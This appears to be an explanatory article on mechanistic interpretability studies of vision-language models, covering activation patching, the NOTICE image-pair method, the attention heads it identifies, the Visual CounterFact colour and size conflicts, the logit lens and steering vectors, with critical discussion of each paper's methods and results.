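# Carsten Eickhoff's group on the mechanistic interpretability of vision-language models

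## The researchers, the models and activation patching

Vision-language models (VLMs) are neural networks that take images and text as input and answer in text. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Since 2024, a group of researchers around Carsten Eickhoff, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, has applied it to VLMs to find out which internal parts carry the visual information when a model answers a question about a picture. The answer alone is seldom enough to tell, because a model that calls a strawberry red may have taken the colour from the picture or from red strawberries in its training data.

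Eickhoff worked at Brown University from 2018 to 2022 and then moved to Tübingen, where he directs the Health NLP Lab, according to the lab's profile page *Carsten Eickhoff*. Two of his doctoral students at Brown are central to the VLM work. William Rudman finished in 2025 and is now a postdoctoral fellow in Austin, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *William Rudman*. Michal Golovanevsky, whom Ritambhara Singh of Brown co-advised, finished in January 2026 and went on to Harvard Medical School. "The group" is therefore shorthand for a collaboration across several labs. Rudman and Golovanevsky are the first two authors on four of its five papers, in an order they settled by coin flip. On the newest paper they are the last two authors, the usual position for senior authors.

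*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a patching method called NOTICE. It appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and was presented at the NAACL conference the next spring. In February 2025, *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs recognise simple shapes. In May 2025, *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures that contradict what they had learned, such as a blue strawberry. In January 2026, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts that misstate what a picture shows. In June 2026, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) returned to the blue strawberry to look for the components that determine the model's answer.

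### Inside the models

A VLM works on tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector for one token is its residual stream. A layer changes it only by adding to it:

$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell-1)} + \text{output of the attention heads} + \text{output of the MLP}$$

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights that sum to one over the tokens it can draw on, then takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. Each layer has many heads that work in parallel. Researchers label them by layer and number, counting from zero, so L3.H0 is head 0 of layer 3. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for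 each vocabulary entry, then converts the logits into probabilities.

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes copying information and tracking context to attention heads, and storing facts to MLPs. It makes sense to begin with the heads because MLPs process each token separately, so any image information in a text token must have come through an attention head at some point. MLPs can still amplify or transform that information, so the group tests both.

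The first two models the group studied differ in how image information reaches the text. In BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), the older design, a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and encodes them, while a separate stack of layers processes the text. In each layer of this text stack, between self-attention (attention among the text tokens) and the MLP, cross-attention heads bring information from the image vectors to the text tokens. In the question-answering version, this stack encodes the question, and a second stack, the answer decoder, produces an answer from the encoded question.

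LLaVA has no such step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, ran the picture through an existing image encoder, CLIP, and multiplied the resulting features $Z_v$ by a trained matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The vectors in $H_v$ have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so image and text tokens can form one sequence, connected by ordinary self-attention. This design is practical because it is modular. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists the tight coupling of BLIP's vision and language parameters as a drawback, because using a new language model typically requires substantial retraining. The group's later patching and ablation studies all use LLaVA-style models.

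In BLIP, image information can reach the text only through cross-attention, so researchers looking for the components that carry visual information know where to start. In LLaVA, any attention head might move information from the image, the question, or both, and researchers need experiments to find out which.

In either design, the language model can use only what the image encoder passes on, which can be little. Rudman and colleagues tested 13 VLMs on regular polygons. In a text-only test, the underlying language models all gave the right number of sides for every named shape from triangle to octagon. Yet ten of the 13 VLMs named a drawn heptagon correctly less than 1% of the time. The encoder seems to be the main cause. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99.1% of a triangle's 20 nearest neighbours in the encoder's vector space were other triangles, while 41.1% of a heptagon's were other heptagons. Rudman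 and colleagues call this "shape-blind", which is a little strong, since an encoder with no information about shape would score about 17% on six equally common shapes. Still, some wrong answers about pictures arise in the image encoder, before any attention head in the language model is involved.

### Activation patching, step by step

The group's basic experiment comes from research on language models. It is a form of causal mediation analysis, in which researchers change one thing inside a system and observe the effect on the output.

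1. Run the model on the original picture and question, and save its activations, the intermediate vectors. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on an altered input, one from which the original answer no longer follows. This is the corrupted run. Golovanevsky and colleagues alter the picture or the text, never both at once.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with its counterpart from the clean run. Everything downstream of that place now computes from the mixture.
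4. Compare the answer scores with those of the plain corrupted run.

Researchers repeat the patch for each combination of layer, token and component type, and average the results over many examples. Lietzow and colleagues patch the whole residual stream after a layer, the output of one attention head, or the output of one MLP. Patching the residual stream narrows the search to a range of layers, and patching heads and MLPs picks out components within that range.

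The NOTICE paper has two measures of a patch's effect. The first starts from the logit difference, the score of the correct answer $\tau$ minus the score of the incorrect one:

$$L(\tau, \tau^{\text{inc}}) = \text{logit}(\tau) - \text{logit}(\tau^{\text{inc}})$$

The effect of the patch is the change in this quantity, $L' - L^*$, where the prime marks the patched run and the star the corrupted run. (Some copies of the paper wrongly show the minus signs in both measures as multiplication dots.) The second measure, restoration probability, is the change in the probability of the correct answer, $P'(\tau) - P^*(\tau)$.

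In the paper's illustration, the clean image shows a puppy and the corrupted image shows a goat. Suppose the question is "puppy or goat?". The numbers in this table are invented, and the probabilities assume that only those two answers are possible.

| Run | Logit, "puppy" | Logit, "goat" | Logit difference | Probability of "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: puppy picture | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
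| Corrupted: goat picture | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Goat picture, head A patched | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Goat picture, head B patched | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Patching head A raises the logit difference by 1.5 and the probability of "puppy" by 0.26, but the model still answers "goat". Patching head B raises them by 3.0 and 0.61, and the answer changes to "puppy". All four runs use the same question, so the shift towards "puppy" must come from the copied activation, which differs between the runs only because the pictures differ.

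The two measures need not agree on size. Head B has twice the effect of head A in logits and more than twice in probability, because probabilities move fastest near an even split. If the corrupted run had started from a logit difference of −6 instead of −2, the same gain of 1.5 would have raised the probability of "puppy" by less than one percentage point, and a researcher looking only at probabilities would probably have passed over the head. Lietzow and colleagues work with logit differences, citing earlier methodological advice, and rescale them so that different examples and models can share one axis:

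$$R = \frac{\Delta^{\text{patched}} - \Delta^{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta^{\text{clean}} - \Delta^{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit difference in each run. A restoration score of 1 means the patch recovers the whole gap between the two runs, and 0 means it recovers none of it. Head A scores 1.5/6 = 0.25 and head B scores 0.5. Lietzow and colleagues use the same picture in both runs but change the question, so they call the runs "source" and "target" instead of "clean" and "corrupted". The arithmetic is the same. They also report a flip rate, the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's top answer.

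A high score shows that a component can restore an answer, but not that the model needs that component to answer correctly. If heads A and B both carried the information that the picture shows a puppy, patching would flag each of them, yet the model could lose either one and still answer correctly using the other. Lietzow and colleagues distinguish sufficiency, which they test with patching, from necessity, which they test with ablation, the removal of a component's contribution. Even "sufficiency" is too strong a word for a component like head A, which gets only a quarter of the way to restoring the answer with the rest of the network running as usual.

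### The starting point in 2023

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. They took a patching procedure that Kevin Meng and colleagues had devised to find where language models store facts, and adapted it to BLIP. Their questions came from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs with one-word answers. BLIP correctly answered 80.23% of the questions about colour, 26.30% of those about location and 3.27% of those about counting, where it tended to write digits but the dataset expected words. Palit and colleagues used only the colour questions, reasoning sensibly that a mechanism should be studied on a task the model does well. Vedant Palit later co-authored both NOTICE and *Forgotten Polygons*.

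For the corrupted run, they altered the photograph's encoding rather than the photograph itself. They multiplied all 577 of BLIP's image vectors (a 24-by-24 grid of patches plus one summary vector) by random noise with a mean of 1 and an adjustable spread. Too little noise leaves nothing to restore, while too much makes restoration impossible. They tried spreads from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5. They then patched one token at one layer at a time, first in the question encoder and then in the answer decoder. Their score has the same form as $R$ but uses the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference. The invented head A would score 0.30 on this scale instead of 0.25.

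Averaged over 200 questions, the effect of patching was almost entirely in the final layers. In the question encoder, only the last of the twelve layers mattered much, and in the decoder, the last three stood out. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process vision and language independently until the final layers, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that do contribute.

BLIP's architecture favours the second interpretation. After a patch at layer 4 of the question encoder, the repaired token attends to the noisy image again through cross-attention in layers 5 to 11, each of which can undo some of the repair. The last layer's output goes straight to the decoder. A peak at the last layer may therefore mark where a repair survives, and be only weak evidence of where the model uses the image. Palit and colleagues were themselves unsure about the noise, and did not settle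 why performance did not fall steadily as they added more.

In this earlier study, Palit and colleagues patched the full output of each layer in both BLIP's decoder and its question encoder, which contains the cross-attention. In the NOTICE paper, Golovanevsky and colleagues describe the study too narrowly, as one of MLP layers in the decoder, and object that it therefore missed the place where picture and text combine. The real limit of Palit and colleagues' tool was that it could not separate a layer's heads from its MLP, or one head from another.

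The NOTICE paper's other complaint is that noise makes the network's inputs unlike its training data, which can make patching results misleading. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk, Rudman attributes the slow progress on multimodal models to this lack of a good way to corrupt an image.

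## Choosing the altered image: the NOTICE method and its findings

The result of activation patching depends partly on how researchers alter the input for the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured this effect in text-only models. To corrupt the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher can add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". In symmetric token replacement, the researcher instead swaps in a similar name with the same number of tokens, such as "Colosseum". The altered prompt is still ordinary text with a definite answer, Rome.

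With noise, patching the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts showed a clear peak around layer 16, much as Kevin Meng and colleagues had found. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, which was absent from the model's training data, does more than remove information. They checked this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain heads attend to the right name and copy it. On normal sentences, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention on average. After noise was added, they gave one name 26% and the other 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that control where they attend brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

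They therefore recommend token replacement wherever possible. They claim only that noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but Golovanevsky and colleagues cite them as having demonstrated that it does.

### Semantic image pairs

NOTICE extends the idea of token replacement to pictures. Each of its semantic image pairs consists of two realistic images that differ in one meaningful property. Golovanevsky and colleagues built most of the pairs from three existing datasets with labels for what each picture shows.

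SVO-Probes labels photographs by subject, verb and object, so a picture labelled "puppy, lying, grass" can be paired with one labelled "goat, lying, grass". MIT-States shows the same kinds of object in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. For this dataset, the researchers chose the alternative state from the same category (colour, shape or texture) and used word vectors to avoid near-synonyms. The third dataset, Facial Expressions, contains small greyscale photographs of faces. The researchers sorted its seven emotions into positive, negative and neutral groups, and chose the alternative emotion from a different group.

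They also made some pairs with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They masked part of a photograph and had the generator fill the gap to match a new description, for example to move a seated man from sand to a chair. This keeps more of the original picture but sometimes adds artefacts such as extra fingers. It worked best with simple words. For example, "grass" gave better pictures than "meadow".

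The researchers tested BLIP-VQA-Base and LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions that each offered two choices, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They corrupted the image by swapping in the other picture of the pair, and the text by replacing both choices with wrong ones of the same token length from another question.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
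| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of the object | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

For each dataset they used 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly, half with the right answer first and half with it second. Some selection is unavoidable, because patching can restore a correct answer only if the model gave one originally. But on SVO-Probes, this selection leaves about one question in six. Random guessing between the two choices would score 50%, so BLIP presumably often gave some other answer, or the right one in the wrong form. The scoring required an exact match, down to capital letters and verb endings. The SVO-Probes results therefore describe BLIP on an unusual subset of questions and may not hold for the rest.

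### Image pairs compared with noise

The choice of corruption made a large difference in VLMs too. When Golovanevsky and colleagues patched whole MLP layers using image pairs, the early and middle layers had clear effects. When they used noise instead, only the last layer did, which fits what Palit and colleagues had found in BLIP. The pairs made with Stable Diffusion gave nearly the same pattern as the paired photographs.

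The NOTICE paper concludes that image pairs are the more reliable method, mainly because earlier research had found middle-layer MLPs to be important. This evidence is indirect and somewhat circular, because one of the main studies it cites, by Meng and colleagues, used noise, and the peak they found faded when Zhang and Nanda switched to token replacement. The agreement between photographs and generated pictures is better evidence, because the two have different flaws. A more direct test would try both kinds of corruption on a VLM whose mechanism is already known, as Zhang and Nanda did with the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small.

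The photographs' main flaw is that they differ in more than the labelled property. A puppy and a goat may both be lying on grass, but the grass, the light and the camera angle are different, and a patch copies the effects of all these differences. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that image encoders recognise objects well despite minor changes of context. Averaging over hundreds of pairs should also help, since a random difference in lighting will favour "puppy" about as often as "goat". Averaging doesn't help when the background correlates with the answer, for example if goats appear in fields more often than puppies do.

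Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, raise the same objection and edit only the part of the image that the question is about. A language model first proposes a change, such as red to green. A segmentation tool then outlines the object, and an image editor repaints only that region. Wang, Hu and Jiang checked the results by hand and threw out about 10%, where the edit had failed or had changed the rest of the picture. They also kept only the cases in which the edit made the model's answer wrong. This is sensible because a patch has little to restore if the model gives the same answer to both pictures.

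### The universal heads

Golovanevsky and colleagues next patched single attention heads, choosing cross-attention heads in BLIP and self-attention heads in LLaVA. In BLIP, they patched at the word in the question that was the correct answer, such as "puppy". Patching at the same position in LLaVA had almost no effect, and the largest average change in logit difference was 0.016. When they patched at "Assistant:", the label at the end of the prompt after which LLaVA writes its answer, some heads produced changes of up to 0.4.

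They take this as a sign that LLaVA stores image information at the end of the prompt, and that self-attention does little to link the answer word to the image. LLaVA's architecture explains at least part of the gap. A patch at the final token affects the answer directly, while a patch at "puppy" affects it only if a head in a later layer carries the change forward. Patching at the final token therefore works well for finding heads that deliver the answer, but it can miss heads that moved information from the image into the question earlier.

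They call a head "universal" if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average on all three datasets. A cut-off like this will nearly always pick out some heads in a single test, but it is interesting that the same heads recur across datasets. Heads that qualified only when the image was corrupted are "vision" heads, those that qualified only when the text was corrupted are "text" heads, and those that qualified in both cases are "multimodal". BLIP has one of each: L5.H3 (vision), L0.H11 (text) and L3.H0 (multimodal).

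The paper is inconsistent about LLaVA's heads. The main text lists seven multimodal heads, including L28.H2. The table has L28.H7 instead and lists L16.H24 twice, while the appendix gives the number as six. The appendix also has an unfilled placeholder, "x / y", where the number of important heads in layers 14 to 18 should be. In the table, 13 of the 21 important heads (twelve vision, two text and seven distinct multimodal) are in those layers. Anyone who wants to reuse the heads should probably rerun the released code first.

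To find out what the universal heads do, the researchers looked at where they attend in the image. In both models, a few uninformative patches attract very high attention on average, and the researchers call these outliers. They describe three roles:

- **Object detection.** BLIP's L3.H0 attends from a word to the matching part of the image, for example from "puppy" to the puppy. With faces, it links the emotion word to the mouth.
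- **Object suppression.** BLIP's L5.H3 attends away from the object and towards the outliers. With faces, it performs outlier suppression instead.
- **Outlier suppression.** BLIP's L0.H11 and all of LLaVA's multimodal heads attend less to the outliers and spread their attention evenly over the other patches.

These are descriptions of attention maps. Patching showed that the heads affect the answer, but the researchers did not, for instance, remove L3.H0 to see whether BLIP then failed to find objects. They acknowledge that attention offers a plausible account of a model's behaviour but not necessarily a faithful one.

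Outlier suppression is the least convincing explanation of the three. LLaVA's multimodal heads changed the answer when the picture changed, so their outputs must carry some information about what it shows. Spreading attention evenly does not explain how. The heads may average over the whole picture, which could be enough to tell a puppy from a goat. They may also attend to the words of the question, which may already contain information from the image. Maps of attention to image patches would not show this second mechanism.

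It is also unclear how universal the NOTICE heads are. Wang and colleagues looked for helpful heads in the same LLaVA model by masking one head at a time on yes-or-no questions. The helpful heads were mostly different for objects, attributes and relations, and none of the eight they list is on the NOTICE list. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. The two studies used different questions and tests, so both lists could be right, but then the NOTICE heads would be universal only for two-choice questions of a certain form.

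### Whether LLaVA's heads link words to image regions

The boldest claim in the NOTICE paper, repeated in its abstract, is that cross-attention heads perform "image-grounding", linking words to the matching regions of the image, and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. But Golovanevsky and colleagues assign roles only to LLaVA's multimodal heads. They do not describe what its twelve vision heads attend to, although these heads responded to changes in the image and not to changes in the text, so they seem more likely to perform grounding.

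Later evidence goes against the claim as they state it. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same model, that consistently attend to the object a phrase refers to. They looked for heads that give the image a large share of their attention and concentrate it in one area. The two that met these criteria most often were L14.H24 and L14.H13, neither of which is on the NOTICE list. By combining the attention maps of three heads, they could draw a box around the right object with 86.5% accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard test set. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned for this kind of task, scored 87.0%.

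So LLaVA has heads that attend to the right place. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) tested by patching whether the model uses them. Their image pairs are close to ideal for this because each shows the same photograph with an object present and with that object painted out. They kept only pairs where the model recognised the object in the first version and not in the second. They also patched each head at all the prompt tokens instead of only the last.

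In LLaVA, a small number of heads, mostly in layers 11 to 16, accounted for most of the effect, both when the model had to confirm that an object was present and when it had to give the object's position. Setting the most important heads to zero reduced localization accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of unimportant heads. The two tasks relied on largely different heads, sharing only two of their top ten. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports a similar test on four VLMs, in which masking the heads that attend most closely to the target region greatly reduced grounding accuracy.

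A later study partly supports the NOTICE claim. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed VLMs six-panel comic strips and looked for heads whose attention follows the panel the model is asked about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they forced the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads to attend to a panel of their choice, and the model then described that panel 83.1% of the time. Chance would be 16.7%, and the same intervention on other heads gave 14.6%. This is strong evidence that self-attention heads can ground words in an image.

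The LLaVA models did much worse. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 39.0%, against 13.8% for other heads, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B reached 35.3%, against 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA family has no comparable mechanism. They tentatively attribute this to the image encoder, which is frozen during training in the LLaVA models but trained together with the language model in the models that did well. Results from Bunny and Ovis1.5, which use the same encoder, fit this explanation. Bunny, with the encoder frozen, reached 8.3%, while Ovis1.5, with it trained, reached 68.7%.

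LLaVA-1.5's result may have a simpler explanation. The model normally shrinks each image to a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so each panel in a strip of six would be only about four patches wide, which leaves little detail to describe. Even so, 39.0% is nearly three times the control figure. The result suggests that grounding heads in LLaVA are weaker or harder to steer, and it points to the model's training as a cause. It does not support a general contrast between cross-attention and self-attention, because Qwen3-VL also uses self-attention.

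Different searches can also find heads that do different parts of the task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares the published gaze heads with heads that contribute to several steps of a visual task. Of the 32 heads that read the chosen region, 23 were among the top 100 gaze heads. Only three of the 18 heads that help work out which region to read were in that top 100, about as many as expected by chance. The NOTICE search in LLaVA is similarly limited because it covers only what heads do at one token. Its result supports a narrow conclusion, that the multimodal heads that most affect LLaVA's answer at the end of the prompt do not focus on the object in question.

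### Shared heads and separate circuits

Some heads matter under both kinds of corruption. Golovanevsky and colleagues also take this to suggest that images and text convey similar information to the model, which they say challenges the common view that VLMs rely mostly on text.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, examined the overlap more directly. They wrote five tasks, each in an image version and an equivalent text version. In the counting task, for example, the model counts the bananas either in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that could account for at least 80% of the performance of each of three VLMs (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B). They corrected the overlap for chance.

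On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the tokens that hold the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the question tokens, and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The NOTICE heads in LLaVA also come from the last token, and the NOTICE table lists 7 of LLaVA's 21 universal heads (33%) as multimodal. The 33% and 38% are not strictly comparable, since Nikankin and colleagues also count MLP neurons and use different models, but they suggest that NOTICE found its shared heads in the part of the computation where sharing is most common. The same heads can help produce the answer whether the evidence came from an image or a text, but this does not mean that the model processes the two in the same way.

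What counts as text also differs between the experiments. Nikankin and colleagues replace the picture with words, while NOTICE keeps the picture and changes the choices in the question. A model needs heads that are sensitive to both the picture and the choices to answer a multiple-choice question about a picture, so finding such a head is little evidence of which of the two dominates.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the model performed almost as well as before when they swapped the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the image and text versions. Swapping the components that process the image or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level of random components. So in these models, different heads and neurons often perform the same function for images and text once the model has taken in the data, and a low overlap between two lists of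 components does not mean that the components work differently.

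## Setting the image against what the model knows

A picture that contradicts common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry, can help show whether a VLM answers from the image or from its prior, which is what it learned in training about how things usually look. But a model that calls the strawberry red may have registered the blue and given the usual answer anyway, or it may never have registered it. Researchers therefore have to check whether the model registered the blue before they can interpret its answer.

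### When the model does not perceive the image

*Forgotten Polygons* shows how a failure of perception can look like reliance on memory. A VLM that calls a heptagon a hexagon gives the more familiar answer, but its image encoder barely distinguishes the two shapes, so the error is poor evidence that the model favors memory over the image.

Rudman and colleagues also tested whether VLMs can count sides at all, using shapes the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Some consisted of two regular polygons joined along a side. If the polygons have $s_1$ and $s_2$ sides, the new shape should have $s_1 + s_2 - 2$, so a triangle on a square has five. (The formula fails for a triangle on a hexagon, where neighbouring sides line up and leave five sides instead of seven.) Most models scored 0% on most of these shapes. They tended to give the same number for every shape, so they were right only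 when a shape had that many sides.

GPT-4o gave the correct number of sides for common symbols such as arrows, stars and plus signs 84% to 89% of the time. But when the researchers put an arrow on top of a plus sign, all 13 models scored 0%. The new shape has 15 sides and a plus sign already has 12, so the extra sides alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the models recall the number of sides associated with a familiar shape instead of counting them.

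Labeling the sides helped only when the prompt told GPT-4o to use the labels. With a random letter on each side of a heptagon, the model gave the right number 7% of the time, and this rose to 93% when the prompt also told it to go through the letters. The same change in prompt raised its score on the arrow and plus sign from 3% to 96%, so it was not answering "seven" every time. The prompt turns counting sides into counting letters, which the model can evidently read. But the letters were already in the image before the prompt mentioned them, so GPT-4o had also failed to use information it could perceive.

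### Visual CounterFact

A study of conflict needs a property that the models perceive reliably, and colour is a good candidate. For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky and colleagues built the Visual CounterFact dataset from objects with a typical colour. They took 190 objects for which at least 30% of participants in a survey had listed a particular colour as a feature, and used GPT-4o to find more. After searching for pictures on a white background, they had 575 objects.

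To choose a wrong colour for each object, they asked LLaVA-NeXT what colour the object usually is and picked at random from the five common colours the model rated least likely. They excluded colours close to the original, such as orange for a red object. A segmentation tool then outlined the object, and they changed its hue but kept its brightness and saturation, so a blue strawberry keeps its texture and shading. The original and recoloured pictures differ much less than the photographs in most of NOTICE's semantic image pairs.

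The dataset also has 877 pairs of pictures about size. GPT-4o estimated the height and width of each object, and the researchers paired objects whose estimated areas differed at least tenfold. In the counterfactual picture, the normally smaller object measures 250 by 250 pixels and the larger one 80 by 80. Both stand on the same dashed line so that the one drawn smaller does not just look farther away. The reversed sizes are a less direct contradiction than a blue strawberry, because pictures often show objects out of scale.

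Each picture comes with a visual question, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and a knowledge question, such as "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red". The visual question also serves as the perception check.

| Model | Visual question, normal image | Visual question, counterfactual image | Knowledge question, normal image | Knowledge question, counterfactual image |
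|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models passed the check, since recolouring lowered their accuracy on visual questions by about four points at most, and the remaining errors were typically between close shades, such as gold and orange. But it lowered accuracy on knowledge questions by 40 to 46 points. For two of the models, accuracy fell even further on knowledge questions about size, from 89.5% to 32.2% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 96.6% to 23.2% for Qwen2-VL.

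High accuracy on knowledge questions with a normal image does not prove that a model has learned the usual colour, because it could get the answer from the picture. Asking the question without a picture would be a better test. The models may also misinterpret the knowledge question. Much of their training consists of questions about an accompanying picture, so they may treat "most strawberries" as referring to the strawberry in the image. If so, the errors reveal more about how a model interprets the question than about how it weighs the image against what it has learned.

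### Following the answer through the layers

To see how the answer develops, Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens, which they call early decoding. It takes the residual stream $r^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the model's final vector:

$$\text{scores at layer } \ell = W_U\,\sigma(r^{(\ell)})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a vector into a score for each vocabulary entry. Comparing the scores for "red" and "blue" at each layer shows which answer is ahead.

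When LLaVA-NeXT received a counterfactual image with a knowledge question, the usual colour became more probable in the middle to late layers, but the colour in the picture overtook it in the final layers. With a visual question, the colour in the picture was clearly more probable by the middle layers, although the probability of the usual colour still rose slightly after that. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models start from their priors and later override them with visual evidence.

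Their counts support this only in part. They recorded a flip whenever the answer that was initially behind moved ahead. On knowledge questions about colour, LLaVA-NeXT flipped at least once in 58% of examples, but Qwen2-VL did so in only 25% and Janus-Pro in 11%. Janus-Pro got about 57% of these questions wrong, so in many of its errors the colour in the picture must have been ahead from the start. In the examples where Janus-Pro flipped, it moved towards the usual colour an average of 0.69 times and away from it 0.50 times. The idea that the model favours its prior first and the image later therefore fits LLaVA-NeXT better than the other two models.

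The logit lens can also miss information. Early layers may represent a colour in a form that $W_U$ cannot decode, so an answer can be present well before its score rises. In later experiments on the same kind of conflict, Lietzow and colleagues came to almost the opposite view, that the image supplies the default answer and a small set of heads overrides it with the prior.

### Steering between the image and the prior

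The logit lens only reads the model's activations. To change them, Golovanevsky and colleagues computed steering vectors, directions that push the model's answers one way when added to its activations. They ran the model on each counterfactual image with both questions and saved the final token's vector $h$ at each layer's MLP. They then averaged the difference over the $D$ examples in the dataset:

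$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{\text{this}} - h_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding $S_{\text{image}}$ to the final token's vector pushes the model towards the image. Its negative, $S_{\text{prior}} = -S_{\text{image}}$, pushes the model towards the prior.

The two runs for the blue strawberry use the same picture and differ only in the question, so subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of changing "most" to "this". Part of that effect is probably specific to strawberries, a shift from red to blue that would not help with a banana. Averaging over many objects should remove most of this object-specific part.

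Suppose $h$ had only two numbers. The first is high when the answer should come from the picture, and the second is positive for blue and negative for red.

| Picture | "This" question | "Most" question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue strawberry | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Red blueberry | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The colour values cancel, leaving a steering vector of (2, 0). Adding it to the strawberry's "most" vector gives (3, −1). The second number still corresponds to red, but the first now matches its value for a "this" question, so later layers can bring in blue from the picture. In the real models, the researchers applied the vectors over a range of layers, such as layers 16 to 19 when steering LLaVA-NeXT towards the colour in the image.

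The table gives the share of answers that steering changed in the intended direction.

| Model | Colour, prior to image | Colour, image to prior | Size, prior to image | Size, image to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. In the November conference version, Golovanevsky and colleagues report higher averages for steering from prior to image, 99.3% for colour and 80.8% for size.

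The preprint's success rates cover only inputs that the model originally got wrong, so the score without steering is 0% by design. The rates don't count any correct answers that steering would make wrong. If the image-to-prior test used the knowledge questions that Qwen2-VL got wrong, fixing 56.8% of those errors would raise its colour accuracy from 47.5% to about 77% at best. That would still be ten points below its score with normal images.

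The paper is less clear about which inputs the researchers used to test steering towards the image. Taken literally, their description refers to visual questions that the model had answered wrongly. That would leave only about 100 of the 575 recoloured pictures for each model, and the paper attributes most of those errors to close shades, not to the prior. However, one of its plots shows steering towards the image starting from "most" questions.

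The researchers also seem to have tested the method on the same examples they used to develop it. The formula averages over Visual CounterFact, and the preprint gives the layer ranges that worked best for each model, task and direction, without mentioning a separate test set. The averaging is probably a minor problem, since each picture contributes less than 0.2% of a colour vector. Choosing the best of many layer ranges is more likely to inflate the results, though hardly enough to explain success rates around 90%. A test on new objects, with the layers fixed in advance, would show whether the results are inflated.

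Golovanevsky and colleagues take the gap between the two directions as a sign that overriding a prior is easier than restoring it. Their choice of layers can't easily explain the gap, because they chose layers the same way for both directions. The choice of examples might explain it. If steering towards the prior started from failed knowledge questions, the word "most" had already failed to produce the usual colour in every one of them. These examples may be harder to steer, because the vector adds more of the change that this word makes.

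The researchers suspected that steering works by changing how much the model attends to the image. In LLaVA-NeXT's colour task, changing the question from "most" to "this" raised the share of attention on image tokens by at most 13.1%, while steering raised it by up to 40.0%. But attention is unlikely to be the whole mechanism, because in Janus-Pro's size task steering raised attention to the image by at most 2.4% and still changed 71.4% of the answers. Steering cannot identify which heads or MLPs resolve the conflict, because a steering vector alters the final token's whole vector.

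### When the prior wins

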